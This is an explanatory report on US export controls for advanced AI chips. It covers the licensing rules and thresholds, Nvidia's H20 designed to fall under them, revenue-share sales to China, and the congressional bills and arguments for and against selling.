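# US export controls on advanced AI chips: prosecutions, licensed sales to China and government revenue shares

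## How the United States controls exports of AI chips

The United States uses licences to restrict exports of advanced AI chips, the processors used to build and run artificial intelligence. Anyone sending the most capable of these chips to China needs a licence from the Commerce Department, and for most of the period since October 2022 the department's policy has been to refuse one. Federal prosecutors bring criminal cases against people who ship without a required licence. Since August 2025 the government has also agreed to certain sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. Both the wisdom and the legality of this arrangement are disputed. Most of the argument concerns chips sold by Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, and its smaller American rival AMD.

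### What an AI chip does

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of billions of numbers known as weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the user's input by those weights and adds up the products, layer after layer. AI chips do many thousands of these calculations at once. The industry calls them accelerators, and also GPUs because most descend from graphics processors. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) gives language processing and autonomous systems as examples of work that depends on them.

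Training a model means finding good values for its weights. The developer feeds it enormous quantities of data in batches and adjusts the weights a little after each one. Because a batch holds many examples, the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it many times, so the main limit is usually how fast the chip does arithmetic. During inference, which means running a finished model, a language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chip has to read through the weights again for each token. The main limit is then usually memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, as the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

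A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can read the whole model about 48 times a second. In the simplest setup, the chip has to read the whole model to produce each token, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip computes.

Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Regulators therefore have to consider three speeds: how fast a chip does arithmetic, how fast it moves data to and from memory, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The published US thresholds have covered arithmetic speed throughout. They covered the speed of links between chips for about a year, and they did not cover the memory speed of a finished AI chip until January 2026.

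### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules, grants licences and investigates breaches. The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which also sets the criminal penalties. ECRA lets BIS put a rule into force without first publishing a draft for comment, as it has done with the chip rules. When companies complained that the first chip rule had come too suddenly, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

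Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use.

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, the Commerce Control List, in which every entry has a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and servers and other computers that contain them come under 4A090, so a chip is still controlled when it is built into a larger machine. The controls also apply to chips made abroad, such as Nvidia's, which are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. BIS claims authority over these through its "foreign direct product" rules, which cover foreign-made goods produced with American technology. After a chip's first sale, sending it from one foreign country to another (re-export) or handing it to a new owner in the same country can require a new licence.

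BIS sorts destination countries into groups. China is in Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo. The chip controls began with China, and in 2023 BIS extended them to the rest of D:5, Macau and some countries in two other groups. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

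Whether a chip needs a licence depends partly on who receives it. BIS publishes an Entity List of organisations that face extra licence requirements, many of them Chinese institutes and companies with military ties. Since November 2023, licence requirements have also depended on where a company is headquartered, so a chip bound for a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence if the firm receiving it or that firm's ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

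Restricted end uses include nuclear weapons, missiles and military intelligence. Controls based on end use alone would leave civilian buyers in China unrestricted, but exporters often cannot tell how a buyer will use a product. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, makes forbidden uses of chipmaking tools harder to spot. The same reasoning applies to the chips, and suppliers need a licence to sell them to any buyer in China, whether an online retailer or an army laboratory.

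The exporter applies to BIS, which decides together with other agencies, chiefly the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. They follow a review policy that BIS has set in advance for the item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts, with no starting presumption. Some destinations have a presumption of approval. Firms apply more readily when denial is not presumed, so when BIS moved one class of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it expected about 100 more applications a year.

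### October 2022: a limit on arithmetic and links

Nvidia and AMD received notices limiting their exports in late August 2022, before the general rule of 7 October, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's client alert *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its own citizens. Under the rule, most applications to send advanced computing chips to China would face a presumption of denial.

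BIS drew the line with two conditions, and a chip had to meet both of them to need a licence under the new entry. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. And it had to reach a score of 4,800 for processing speed, a measure that BIS has since named total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the definition in its later, tidier form:

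TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The formula doubles this number because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together. If it can work in several number formats, the highest score counts.

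Multiplying by bit length puts the formats on one scale. A chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so counting operations alone would make the same chip look twice as fast at 8 bits. Multiplied by bit length, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

The inputs come from the manufacturer's manuals and brochures, adjusted to exclude sparsity, a technique that speeds up calculations by skipping zeros in the data. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. BIS counts only dense calculations, which skip nothing, and this halves the figure to 1,979. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit. The H100's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, so the chip comfortably met both conditions.

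A chip that failed either condition escaped the controls, so Nvidia made two products for China with slower links, the A800 and the H800. They were based on its A100 and H100, and their arithmetic speed stayed close to that of the originals. Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* puts the link speeds of the A800 and H800 at 400 and 450 gigabytes per second.

Slower links reduce performance when thousands of chips work together, which is presumably why BIS had included link speed in the test. But Tom's Hardware reports that by late 2023 it was clear that Chinese developers were training models on the H800 without significant problems.

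### October 2023: performance density

BIS rewrote the test a year later, in a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. The new rule dropped the condition about links, as Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* describes, and kept the 4,800 threshold. That threshold alone covered the H800, because only the chip's links had been limited to meet the earlier test.

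A limit on the speed of a single chip has an obvious weakness, though. A manufacturer can sell several small chips that each stay under it and together do the work of a big one. BIS therefore added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area, measured in square millimetres, includes all logic silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors of modern manufacturing processes. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, the workaround BIS had in mind was combining small chips.

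A chip with a TPP of 1,600 on 200 square millimetres of silicon would now be controlled because its density is 8. Under a speed limit alone, a company could freely export three of these chips to China, and together they would match one chip at the 4,800 limit. A designer can lower the density by slowing the chip or by spreading the same work over more silicon, but either change raises the cost of each unit of computing.

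A data-centre chip has come under 3A090 since then if it meets any of these four tests:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of 5.92 or more;
- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The last two describe mid-range chips that were not controlled in 2022. BIS wanted to control them because they were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily quotes it. It restricted them less than faster chips, letting exporters use a new exception, Notified Advanced Computing, if they told BIS about the shipment in advance. The entry still did not cover chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres if their TPP was below 4,800.

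The rest of the package dealt with evasion of the controls through other countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, licence applications face a presumption of denial for all 22 countries under a US arms embargo and for Macau, and exports to companies headquartered in any of these places need a licence wherever in the world the goods are sent. BIS also published new "red flags", warning signs that exporters should look for in their customers' orders.

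### How the H20 came in under the line

Nvidia responded to the rule within weeks. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), published on 9 November 2023, before the rule took effect, listed the specifications of three new Nvidia products for China. The most powerful was the H20, which used the H100's silicon design with most of its capacity for arithmetic removed.

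The table below shows the calculated scores for the H20 and the other chips that matter most in the dispute. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the MI325X is AMD's competitor to the H200. The processing and memory figures come from Nvidia's published specifications for the H100 and H200, AMD's data sheet for the MI325X, and Tom's Hardware for the H20.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations (trillions per second) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
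|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | not needed | 6,000 |

The density figures for the three Nvidia chips assume a die area of 814 square millimetres, which EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, a specifications database, lists for the H200. This is not the strongest source, but the resulting densities agree with the 2.9 and 19.4 that TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives for the H20 and H100. The MI325X needs no density figure because its TPP alone is more than four times the limit.

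The H20 met none of the four tests, so it needed neither a licence nor a notification. Its TPP of 2,368 is less than half of 4,800. That TPP exceeds 1,600, but the same test also requires a density of 5.92, and the H20's is only 2.9. The middle band begins at a TPP of 2,400, which the H20 misses by 32 points, or a little over 1 per cent. The remaining test requires a density of 3.2, slightly above the H20's. Patel and colleagues described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

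None of the four tests covers memory. Nvidia gave the H20 96 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100, and made the memory faster. The rules also no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia could restore them to the full 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 400 for the A800, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*.

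Training is limited by arithmetic speed, so it takes nearly seven H20s to equal one H100. The H20 has the advantage in inference because it can read the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example from memory about 57 times a second, roughly a fifth more than the H100's 48. Before the H20 reached customers, Patel and colleagues estimated from its specifications that it would run language models more than 20 per cent faster than the H100. The advantage depends on the job, since serving many users at once or processing long documents requires more arithmetic.

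BIS later restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked memory that AI chips use, as a separate product. By February 2025 entry 3A090 had a paragraph covering this memory if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. BIS excluded memory that shares a package with a processor when the package's main function is processing. The H20 fits this exclusion, so Chinese firms could still get the restricted memory by buying H20s.

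BIS had published a threshold, and selling chips below it was lawful and welcomed by some. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, wanted American companies to sell China chips of this kind, as long as the most powerful ones stayed with the United States and its allies (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The H20 was the best chip that American companies could sell to China until the H200 was approved, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Chinese cloud companies bought billions of dollars' worth, partly because their engineers already worked with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. AMD followed with its own reduced-performance chip, the MI308.

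### April 2025: a licence for the H20

In mid-April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 and the MI308 to China by telling their makers that these chips now needed a licence, much as the government had done with the notices of August 2022. BIS had not changed the thresholds in its four tests since 2023, and the H20 was still below all of them.

The administration's aim was less clear than in 2022 or 2023. There was a technical case for the halt, since the H20's value for inference had been public knowledge for seventeen months, but there was also a trade war. Tom's Hardware treats the halt as a bargaining move, noting that the administration blocked sales of chip-design software to China in May, then relented on both after China agreed to a trade deal and eased its limits on exports of some rare earth metals. Both explanations can be true.

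Because of the halt, Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments, and AMD $800 million. In July the administration reversed itself and told Nvidia it could resume shipments, Becher reports. The H20 still needed a licence, so a company could no longer tell from the published thresholds alone whether it was free to sell a chip to China.

The main changes since then:

- August 2025: the administration arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 and MI308 sales to China, according to Tom's Hardware.
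- December 2025: on the 8th, the United States approved exports of the H200 to China on condition that the government receive 25 per cent of the revenue, as Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, report.
- January 2026: on the 13th, by the account of Mayer Brown (2026), BIS released the rule that put chips up to the level of the H200 and MI325X under case-by-case review.
- May 2026: on the 31st, BIS confirmed that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need licences, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
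- November 2026: the United States imposed new export restrictions on AI chips, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported on the 17th.

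## The case for refusing to sell advanced chips to China

On 14 January 2026, the day after BIS released its rule on the H200, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on AI competition with China. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Congress to reverse the decision to sell. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, had already introduced a bill that would let Congress block such sales. Its senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, called the new policy a strategic mistake, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

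### China's shortage of computing power

Pottinger told the committee that leadership in AI depends on engineers, data, electricity, applications and powerful computers. He conceded that China is doing well in most of these, with excellent engineers, plenty of data, heavily subsidised power stations and good apps that its companies give away. But it cannot freely buy the best chips or make enough of its own, which he called the "central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI". Mast made the same point, saying "Xi Jinping hates how badly [the CCP] needs our chips", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

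Much of Pottinger's evidence came from Chinese AI developers, who had met at Tsinghua University in Beijing four days earlier. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said there was at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, citing the shortage of computing power. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said the gap with the United States might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said the main bottleneck was production capacity. These developers know their own constraints, but they also have a reason to complain about them because they want more chips.

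Pottinger also cited Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden. McGuire calculated from Huawei's published plans that the best American chips were about five times more powerful than Huawei's best, and that the gap would grow to seventeen times by 2027. These figures compare individual chips, and a country's total computing power also depends on how many chips its companies can get.

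### Civilian buyers and the armed forces

Pottinger said that H200s would help China with nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, surveillance, autonomous drones and military planning. He compared selling them to selling the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. Khawam (2026) reports in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Khawam points out that AI developers also have a commercial interest in restricting these exports, since they compete with the Chinese firms that would use the chips.

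Both comparisons leave out the chips' civilian uses. A Chinese retailer can use an H200 to answer shoppers' questions, whereas submarine propulsion has no ordinary customers. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that the United States cannot supply the retailer without supplying the army.

Opponents of the sales believe this partly because of military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy that BIS cited when it first imposed the controls. Mast's bill also mentions laws that oblige companies to assist their country's security agencies. Opponents also point to the likely customers, including Tencent, which the US Defense Department lists as a "Chinese Military Company", and Alibaba. Mast has used much the same label for both. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican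 chairman, calls the chips "foundational to economic growth and military power".

It is very hard to prove that Tencent does not use its AI chips for military work, although its place on the Pentagon's list is not proof that it does. The January rule requires exporters to certify that their Chinese customers have procedures to keep the military from using the chips. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that these certifications face "significant verification challenges", and Khawam adds that a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. Meeks doubted that the administration would choose the right customers in the first place. McGuire concluded that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, and that the only sensible course is to sell none.

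### Slower chips in large numbers

The administration does not license Blackwell chips for China, only older or slower ones. McGuire argues that this restriction is not enough, because Chinese firms are so short of computing power that any American chips would add critical capacity.

A developer can split training across many chips and make up for slower ones by buying more, about seven H20s for each H100. The substitution is imperfect because the larger group needs more electricity and networking equipment, and its chips spend more time waiting for data. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, so a developer using it needs few if any extra chips. Khawam writes that the January rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, enough to train models as good as the best American ones at the time.

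McGuire also says that Huawei is failing to make up for inferior chips with larger numbers of them. Chinese factories cannot make enough chips, as Yao complained at Tsinghua. Buyers of Nvidia's older chips can make up for lower quality with quantity, and licensed sales would provide the quantity that Huawei cannot. This part of the case therefore weakens as Chinese production grows.

The administration's main reply is that Chinese companies with access to American chips will have less reason to develop their own. BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* quotes Pottinger calling this a "fantasy". In his testimony he said that Beijing had set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. He also quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association,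 as saying that China imports technology to catch up and eventually take the lead. The spending is better evidence than Wei's statement, because an industry official would say that in any case.

### American buyers and the GAIN AI Act

Another argument for refusal is that exports leave fewer chips for American buyers. In September 2025 Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. Pottinger also argued that China's subsidised companies would use the chips to take business from American AI developers and cloud providers.

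Carson's claim is true only while chips are scarce. Making H200s for China could mean fewer new chips for Americans, even if American companies want Blackwell chips rather than H200s, because different generations can compete for the same high-bandwidth memory and factory time.

The GAIN AI Act would turn this argument into law. Its Senate sponsors are Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican Jim Banks. A company applying to export advanced chips to China would have to certify that it had given American buyers the right of first refusal and had no backlog of American orders, according to Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips*. It would also have to give public notice at least 15 business days, or about three weeks, before it could sell, ExecutiveGov reports.

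The GAIN AI Act divided the industry. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) lists Microsoft, which buys AI chips in bulk, among the bill's supporters, and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association among its opponents. The White House feared that the bill would undermine a strategy of selling American chips worldwide, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warns of damage to the global market for American chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* likens the bill to the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule and objects that it covers even older chips. Supporters can answer that the bill does not itself forbid exports, because a company can apply to sell abroad once it has filled its American orders.

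The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Negotiators dropped it from the final text after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, Khawam reports. Moolenaar's separate House bill went to the Foreign Affairs Committee on 31 October 2025 and had gone no further by April 2026, according to LegisLetter's *GAIN AI Act of 2025*. BIS nevertheless adopted part of the idea in January. Under its rule, Nvidia must certify that the United States has enough H200s before shipping any to China, and China may receive no more than half the number sold to American customers.

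### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the US House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) on 18 December, ten days after the administration approved H200 sales. The bill borrows from the law on arms sales. Before approving a licence for China or five other countries, BIS would have to send the application to two congressional committees and wait 30 days. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution forbidding the sale.

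BIS would also have to make three certifications:

- that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly;
- that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to Americans;
- that the sale will not harm the American lead in total installed computing power.

These certifications could stop more sales than Congress would. Officials would struggle to make the first one for Tencent while the Defense Department lists it as a military company. The third, if read strictly, would rule out almost any sale, because every chip installed in China narrows the American lead a little. The bill would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration gave Congress a national security strategy on chip exports. It would cover any data-centre chip with memory bandwidth of at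 least 1,400 gigabytes per second, which includes the H20.

On 21 January 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a stricter version by 42 to 2. It would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China outright for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

Banks, Warren and four other senators from both parties followed on 30 April with the US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Their bill would make BIS refuse any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. The H200 is well below that limit, and AMD's MI325X is just below it. For chips that first went on the market after 1 January 2026, the limits are much lower and resemble those of 2023, to stop Nvidia designing another product to fit under them. A new chip with the H20's scores would again avoid automatic refusal, although its fast memory would oblige BIS to notify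 Congress. The Senate bill keeps the House bill's 30-day wait but omits its fast-track joint resolution, so Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to block a sale.

The bill became milder as it advanced. By July, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the ban on the most advanced chips would last 18 months, and the bill's sponsors were presenting it as support for Trump's policy. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that sales would not harm American supply, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access, which is much easier than certifying that a buyer will never help the Chinese military.

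Supporters then attached the bill to the 2027 defence bill, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December 2026. The House released the text five days later. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) write in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, but not what form that power would take. McGuire told them that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Other provisions would make companies track their chips and would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

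As of 8 December the bill was not yet law, and the House could vote on it within days. Its ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would write existing administration policy into law. The ban would not cover the H200, a less advanced chip whose sale to China Pottinger had asked Congress to stop.

### Congress or the President

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, objected to the bill on principle. He wrote "Correct" when he shared a social media post describing it as an assault on presidential authority.

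This is weak as a constitutional objection. The Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", and the President controls exports under laws that Congress wrote. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, cites a close precedent. In its defence bill for 1999, Congress responded to worries about China by moving control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

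A better argument against the joint resolution is that it would rarely stop a sale. A President who wants the sale can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Mast's original bill would give Congress 30 days to do all this, and the President may take ten of those days, not counting Sundays, to decide on a veto. Since the 1970s, members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, and none has blocked a sale.

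Khawam replies that review of arms sales works mostly through private talks. The State Department tells the committees about a planned sale weeks before the formal notice, and it generally waits if a senior member objects. The notice also makes the sale public, so an unpopular sale hurts the administration politically. But this process depends on the administration's goodwill. In February 2025 the administration ignored a committee's objection and went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel. An administration that dislikes the chip law might ignore objections to chip sales too.

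Exporters complain of delay and uncertainty. A 30-day wait matters in a business where products age quickly, and the Senate bill would have extended it to 60 days in summer. The sponsors answer that the wait applies only to sales to adversaries. Both the House and Senate bills would have exempted approved American cloud companies from some licence requirements when they install chips they own in other countries. Carson praised this combination of oversight and "faster exports to trusted allies" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wanted chip controls kept out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry.

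An outright ban is also hard to adapt as technology changes, because Congress may leave a law in place long after the reasons for it have gone. For this reason Khawam would prefer review to a ban even for the most advanced chips, though he sees no plausible emergency in which the United States would need to send them to China. The 18-month limit in the current bill meets much of this objection, but it also means that supporters of denial would have to win the argument again in 2028.

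### What has to be true

The case for refusal depends on whether it would keep computing power out of China. If Chinese companies can smuggle the chips in or rent them in other countries, the United States loses the sales and China still gets much of the computing power. The case also depends on Chinese factories staying far behind for years and on licensed chips adding to the supply from those factories. If Chinese buyers took Nvidia chips in place of Huawei's, China would gain less.

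The supply argument holds only if American customers are waiting for the same chips, or for the memory and factory time needed to make them. The military argument depends on licence conditions failing in practice, but so far its supporters have mostly shown that nobody can verify those conditions.

Pottinger takes for granted that Beijing will pursue its own chips just as hard whether or not it can buy American ones. Mast and his cosponsors were less sure, and their bill would have ordered the Director of National Intelligence to determine whether that is true.

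## The case for selling older or slower chips under licence

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for selling to China at greater length than anyone else. He made the case in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued against it, and defended it again before Congress in December. Members of the Trump administration have made parts of the same case. Nvidia has a lot of money at stake, but Huang also knows better than most people how hard it is to move a customer off Nvidia's chips.

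Supporters of licensed sales argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's software will keep needing its chips, and that Huawei will gain those customers if Nvidia cannot sell to them. They also argue that sales help fund American research, and that the United States keeps its lead because the newest chips stay out of China.

### Dependence on Nvidia's software

Programmers have spent years building tools and programs on Nvidia's CUDA software, and a developer who switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retune some of that work. Huang told Patel that drivers can easily change car brands, but that computing platforms such as x86 and Arm, the processor designs in most of the world's computers and phones, are very hard to replace.

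When the administration let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted to sell China enough chips "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). The stack is the chips, software and tools on which an AI product runs.

Huang is also thinking about customers outside China. Chinese companies publish many of the world's open models, whose weights anyone can download, and he says they build them on Nvidia's technology. If they tuned the models for Huawei's chips instead, buyers in India, Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia would get the best performance from these models on Chinese hardware. He told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

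Patel answered that large developers already use several kinds of chip. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's. He added that Chinese customers bought Teslas and iPhones for years without becoming locked in, and that Chinese carmakers and phone makers now dominate. Huang replied that moving a model takes a lot of work and that customers in developing countries will want something that works out of the box.

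They may both be right, but about different customers. Switching takes money and time, which Anthropic has and a small firm in Nairobi perhaps doesn't. China's biggest AI companies look more like Anthropic, and their government can press them to switch. OODA Loop, citing the Financial Times, reports that Lutnick's remark insulted some of China's senior leaders and intensified the country's effort to give up foreign chips. Customers who expect to lose a supplier also prepare for it, and Chinese buyers had good reason to expect that after Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025.

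### Huawei's home market

Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero (Fortune, 2025). He argues that the customers Nvidia lost have turned to Chinese suppliers. Their orders help fund Huawei's next design, and their engineers find faults in its chips and write software for them. Sacks made a similar argument in July 2025, saying that American companies needed to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

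In remarks prepared for House members on 1 December 2026, Huang warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", the generation of mobile networks in which Huawei became a leading supplier (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). The comparison is doubtful because Lucent, once the dominant American maker of network equipment, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, long before Washington restricted Huawei.

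Pottinger objects that Beijing will pay for a chip industry whatever Nvidia does. Patel objected instead that Huang seemed to be saying both that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips were much better and that China would manage just as well without them. Huang saw no contradiction, because buyers with no better choice take what they can get. That explains why Huawei gets the orders, but it also implies that Chinese developers would do better with Nvidia's chips. Huang did not really deny this: "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

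The case for licensed sales depends heavily on how many chips Chinese factories can make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power and Huawei can make only 60. If Nvidia sells them 30, Huawei still sells its 60, and China has 90 units instead of 60. If Huawei can make all 100, Nvidia's 30 units replace 30 of Huawei's, and China's total stays the same. Nvidia's sales therefore hurt Huawei most when they add least to China's computing power. Huang thinks China is close to the second situation and says Huawei has shipped "millions" of chips. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who complained in January about production capacity, described a situation closer to the first.

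Even in the first situation, Huawei might have to cut its prices, and its customers would have less reason to put up with its software. But the American government cannot create this competition alone. China was already refusing most deliveries of the H200 before Nvidia stopped shipping it in November 2026, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in the article that Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips.

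### Money for American research

Supporters of chip exports commonly add that foreign sales pay for research at home. Designing a chip costs the same however many the company sells, so every extra sale helps pay for the next design. Huang made a more general claim when he asked Patel to acknowledge that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial".

Revenue from China could be large, as Huang valued the country's AI market at $50 billion in May 2025. But licensed sales were far smaller. EconoTimes reports that H200 shipments to customers based in China brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026. That is too little to have paid for much research.

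It is also unclear whether Nvidia is short of research money. When Patel asked why the company did not develop several radically different chips at once, Huang said that it could, but had no better idea than its present design. He added that with more money he would spend more on that design. Nvidia is also rich enough to invest in American AI developers that cannot afford its chips. The research argument would be stronger for a smaller chipmaker, or for Nvidia in a slump. It is also stronger when combined with the argument about Huawei, which may need Chinese customers' money more than Nvidia does.

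### The newest chips stay at home

In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang agreed that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He had told Patel that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, was for the United States.

Patel doubted that this was enough, citing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model the company had held back because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. He argued that American companies could repair their systems before anyone else had such a model because an American developer with more computing power had built one first. Every chip sold to China would shorten the time available for repairs. It would also let an attacker run more copies of a hacking model once one existed, which would make the model more dangerous.

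Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, which China already had in abundance. He said that with plenty of electricity, Chinese developers could make up for slower chips by using four or ten times as many. He thought it safer for American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other and agree on what AI should not do. He also complained that Patel's logic would forbid selling ordinary processors, memory chips or even electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict some of the technology for making advanced memory.

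Huang answered that China already has enough computing power to train a dangerous model, so it is too late to deny it chips. That argument relies on a threshold, but Patel was making a claim about speed and scale and said explicitly that no key threshold was involved. More chips can help China build a model months sooner, even if it would have built it eventually.

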